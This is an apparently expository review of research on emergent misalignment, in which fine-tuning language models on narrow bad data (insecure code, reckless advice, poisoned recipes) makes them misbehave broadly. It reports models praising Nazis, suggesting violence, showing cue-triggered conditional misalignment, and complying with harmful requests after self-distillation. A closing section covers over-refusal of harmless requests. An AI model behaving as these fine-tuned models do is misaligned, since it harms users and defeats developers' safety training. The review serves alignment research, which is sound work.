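If extra capacity lets a model distinguish concepts, a larger model should apply what it learns only to cases like those in its training data. Fine-tuning is a good test of this because the developer decides exactly what the training examples cover. The best-known failure is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on other subjects too.

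### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers gave no warning of them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

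Two control conditions helped to identify the cause. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, they contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. Neither made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. Insecure code therefore caused the effect only when it appeared where an honest assistant would not have written it.

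The main test was a set of eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment (roughly, how well it fits what developers want from a harmless assistant). An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned by this definition. However, Betley and colleagues had picked those eight questions because they had already produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

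The effect also varies a lot between questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and compared GPT-4o after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. The insecure-code model's alignment score was 32 points lower on a question about what it would wish for, but less than 3 points lower when the user just mentioned being bored.

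### The narrow lesson is possible but harder to learn

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in much smaller open models, including one with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of code, which made the misaligned answers more coherent. Even training a rank-1 adapter, which can change the model's activity in only one direction, produced the effect.

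The same group then asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. They found that it could if they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. But it was easier for the model to learn to behave badly in general, because it could then fit the training examples with a smaller change to its weights, and disturbing the weights did less damage to that fit.

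This result is evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the overgeneralisation. A model without the capacity to distinguish medicine from other subjects could not have learned the narrow lesson under any penalty, but this model did learn it when the penalty was applied. Without the penalty, it learned the broad lesson, which needed less change. This preference for the smaller change is a form of simplicity bias.

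A simple calculation shows how a broad behaviour can be easier to learn than a narrow one. Suppose a model represents medical questions as (1, 0.3) and all other questions as (1, −0.3). The first number stands for what requests for advice have in common, and the second for the subject. Fine-tuning has to find weights that raise the harmfulness of medical answers by 1.

- The smallest weights that do this are (0.92, 0.28), with a squared length of 0.92. They also raise the harmfulness of other answers by 0.83.
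- The weights that leave other answers unchanged are (0.5, 1.67), with a squared length of 3.03.

Both sets of weights fit the medical examples perfectly, but the narrow set has 3.3 times the squared length of the other. It is also less stable, because noise proportional to each set's length would give it 3.3 times the average squared error on medical questions.

A larger model could spread narrow training more or less widely than a smaller one. If it represented the subjects more distinctly, as (1, 1) and (1, −1), the smallest weights would be (0.5, 0.5), and they would not affect other answers. But if it had a stronger representation of what all requests for advice have in common, the training would affect other answers more. Evidence that larger models share more features between languages suggests that extra capacity doesn't always reduce sharing.

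### Telling cases apart and generalising anyway

A model can apply a lesson too widely because it fails to distinguish new cases from its training examples, as the narrow network did with penguins and other birds. It can also do so when it distinguishes the cases well but infers a general trait from the examples, such as a willingness to harm users. More capacity could help a model distinguish cases, but it would not obviously stop the model from inferring a trait, and might make it better at doing so.

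The control with legitimate requests changed only the requests, not the answers, which suggests that GPT-4o distinguished the two kinds of request. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the same distinction inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by calculating how each training example would change the weights. Examples of the same kind changed the weights in similar directions, while the changes from legitimate examples were often at right angles or opposed to those from unexplained ones.

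This shows that the model responds differently to the two kinds of request, but it probably overstates the difference. Giordani subtracted the mean from the changes before comparing them. If that was the mean of both kinds together, subtracting it would make almost any difference between them look like opposition. For example, the changes (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (1, 0), changes it to −1.

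*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can limit how widely it applies such a lesson. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When they moved the questions to a maritime setting, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of those to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The model had limited its misalignment to certain contexts, but these extended beyond fish recipes.

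They found something similar with code. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. The rate rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The legitimate requests were also a less clean control than they had seemed, because GPT-4.1 trained on them misbehaved when the test questions contained cues from those requests. In these experiments, changing the data changed when the model misbehaved, while its size stayed the same.

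Evidence also suggests that models infer a general trait. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found that fine-tuning on bad examples made some features more active, including one that corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening that feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar effects from strengthening and weakening such features in four open models, and trace the features to web pages about villains and domination.

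A model with such a feature can easily fit thousands of bad answers by strengthening that feature instead of learning a new rule about code. Wang and colleagues found further support for this using reinforcement learning. They rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers without showing it any examples, and it became broadly misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training examples. Prompts further from the training examples tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to act as an evil character did not produce this pattern.

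The canary's facts spread to the penguin in the linear network in the same way, in proportion to the overlap between their representations. The correlation is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues report it for the layer where it was strongest. In three of their four datasets, all but insecure code, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more scope for a harmful answer. The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

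The two accounts are partly compatible, because training could strengthen a general trait that has more effect on prompts similar to the training data. Neither account requires the model to confuse code with medicine.

Giordani offers another explanation, that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and the model falls back on what it learned from raw text. If this were the whole cause, emergent misalignment would be closer to forgetting than to overgeneralisation. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training, which suggests that losing this training is not the whole cause.

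### Size in twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein made the most detailed case that larger models are more susceptible to spreading narrow training too widely. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They did the same with secure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It completed each sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

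The table shows how much lower the score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, in two training runs. A dagger marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. "Base" models have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06† | 4.42† |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29† |
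| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 1.02† | 1.21† |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06† |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37† |
| Qwen3, base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00† |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8 billion | 0.07 | not reported |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

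Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and severity of misalignment was 0.67 with GPT-4o included. It rose to 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice.

They also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. They saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs with a significant increase in misalignment, that version had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average, and at least 90% in five of them. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model they reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment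 and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

If a model learns most of a task before the training affects its behaviour elsewhere, it must have enough capacity to learn the task narrowly. This supports the view that the spread comes from what further training favours. But stopping training early did not work for medical advice, where all 12 models became misaligned well before they had finished learning the task. This was partly because the test sentences covered harm and safety, which are much closer to reckless medical advice than to insecure code.

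Stopping training early may also hide some of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein prompted the early version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as telling it to be evil. It gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and much more often than the version trained on secure code (21% to 27%). The early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did not clearly resemble its fully trained version in this way.

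### What else differed between the models

The correlation depends heavily on a few models. Among the nine open models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation calculated from the table is about 0.3, too weak to mean much with so few models. GPT-4o's size is also uncertain because OpenAI has not published it, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

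The largest models also differ from the others in design, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion and the largest Qwen3 about 22 billion. Counting only the parameters used per token, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were the largest open models in the study, and neither was consistently affected. It isn't obvious which count better reflects capacity, since all the parameters can store information but only some are used for each token.

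The overall correlation is less clear within model families. The average effect in the Qwen3 assistants rose from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion, but in the Llama assistants it fell from 0.20 at 8 billion to −0.02 at 70 billion. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same number of parameters, yet the average effect was 3.74 in the assistant and 1.82 in the base model. Training before the experiment can therefore matter as much as a large difference in size.

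Size may also have affected how much the models learned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for one pass through the data, but set each learning rate using a rule that depends on the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rises as the loss on the narrow training data falls. A larger model could therefore become more misaligned just because it learned more from the same 5,400 examples. A fairer comparison would stop each model at the same training loss, then measure its misalignment outside the narrow task.

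Zhang and colleagues also tried to find a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the finding that a narrow solution is hard to reach without a penalty. Stopping early can still help, since a model can write insecure code well while its training loss is still falling.

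A model's earlier training also affects its answers after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between the scores of fine-tuned models and those of their base models on the same questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Two models of the same size could therefore respond differently to the same bad examples because of what they had already learned.

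Small models might look safer than they are because some of their harmful answers are too incoherent to count. If 20% of a small model's answers are harmful but only a quarter of those are coherent, a test that counts only coherent harmful answers would report 5%. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the effect in small models using their datasets, which reduce this problem. Schreiber and Goldstein also found it with medical advice, even at 4 billion parameters. An apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters therefore applies, at most, to insecure code.

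### Other comparisons by size

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of bad examples, using the same learning rate throughout, and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured

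$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the share of coherent answers that show it. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has risen by half of the amount it could.

A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model had the highest average, at 0.57, followed by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 0.31. Within the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter models had nearly equal averages, at 0.217 and 0.220. Within Qwen3, the 32-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower average (0.197) than the 8-billion-parameter model (0.236).

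Some of these differences may not reflect a change in the models' dispositions. The Ministral model lost nearly 7 points on general tests of ability, so some of its worse answers may have come from reduced ability. The smaller Qwen3 model's coherence rate fell by 27 points, compared with 13 for the larger one, leaving fewer of the smaller model's answers to score. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Because none of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, these results can't rule out a stronger effect in much larger models.

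Other studies of some of the same models have reached different conclusions. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that training on bad medical advice made about 42% of the larger Qwen3 model's answers misaligned, compared with 0% to 9% for the smaller one. They also cite Dickson (2025), who tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the trend could have been chance. These results are inconsistent, so the data, training procedure and test probably matter more than size below 70 billion parameters.

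Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much more regular increase with size, using a different kind of training. It works as follows:

1. The model answers one of 20 harmful requests, with a harmless cue such as "Excellent" added to the prompt. At first it refuses or gives a safe answer.
2. Training makes the model more likely to give the same answer without the cue.
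3. The updated model answers the next request, and the process repeats.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. After many rounds, the models began to comply with harmful requests of many other kinds. Compliance rose by about 64 points in the largest model but fell slightly in the smallest.

Part of this trend arises because the smaller models complied with more harmful requests before the narrow training, so they had less room to get worse. The larger models also respond more strongly to a cue in the prompt, which gives this method a stronger effect to amplify. If that is the main reason for the trend, larger models generalise the narrow training more widely because they use context better. That would still be a disadvantage of size, but it would not show that larger models distinguish fewer cases.

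### Refusing harmless requests

Models can also overgeneralise from useful training. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) and the larger OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) test for this with prompts that look dangerous but aren't.

A low refusal rate on these prompts doesn't show that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well, because a model that never refuses anything would score perfectly. The refusal rate on harmful requests matters too. Suppose a small model refuses 10% of harmless requests and 60% of harmful ones, while a large model refuses 15% and 95%. The large model refuses more harmless requests, but it separates the two kinds much better. Its odds of refusing are about 108 times as high for a harmful request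 as for a harmless one, compared with 13.5 times for the small model.

The smaller Qwen3 models complied with more harmful requests to begin with, so they might also refuse fewer harmless ones without understanding either kind better. Claude Opus 4.5 was much harder to push into refusing harmless requests than the two smaller Claude tiers, but the search that found this did not measure how often each model refused harmful ones.

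A useful test would give several sizes of one model family the same safety training, then compare their responses to pairs of requests with similar wording but different purposes, one harmful and one harmless. If larger models represent the difference better, they should refuse more of the harmful requests than smaller models that refuse the same share of harmless ones. If a model's internal activity distinguishes the two requests in a pair but its answers don't, the problem is how widely it applies the rule.
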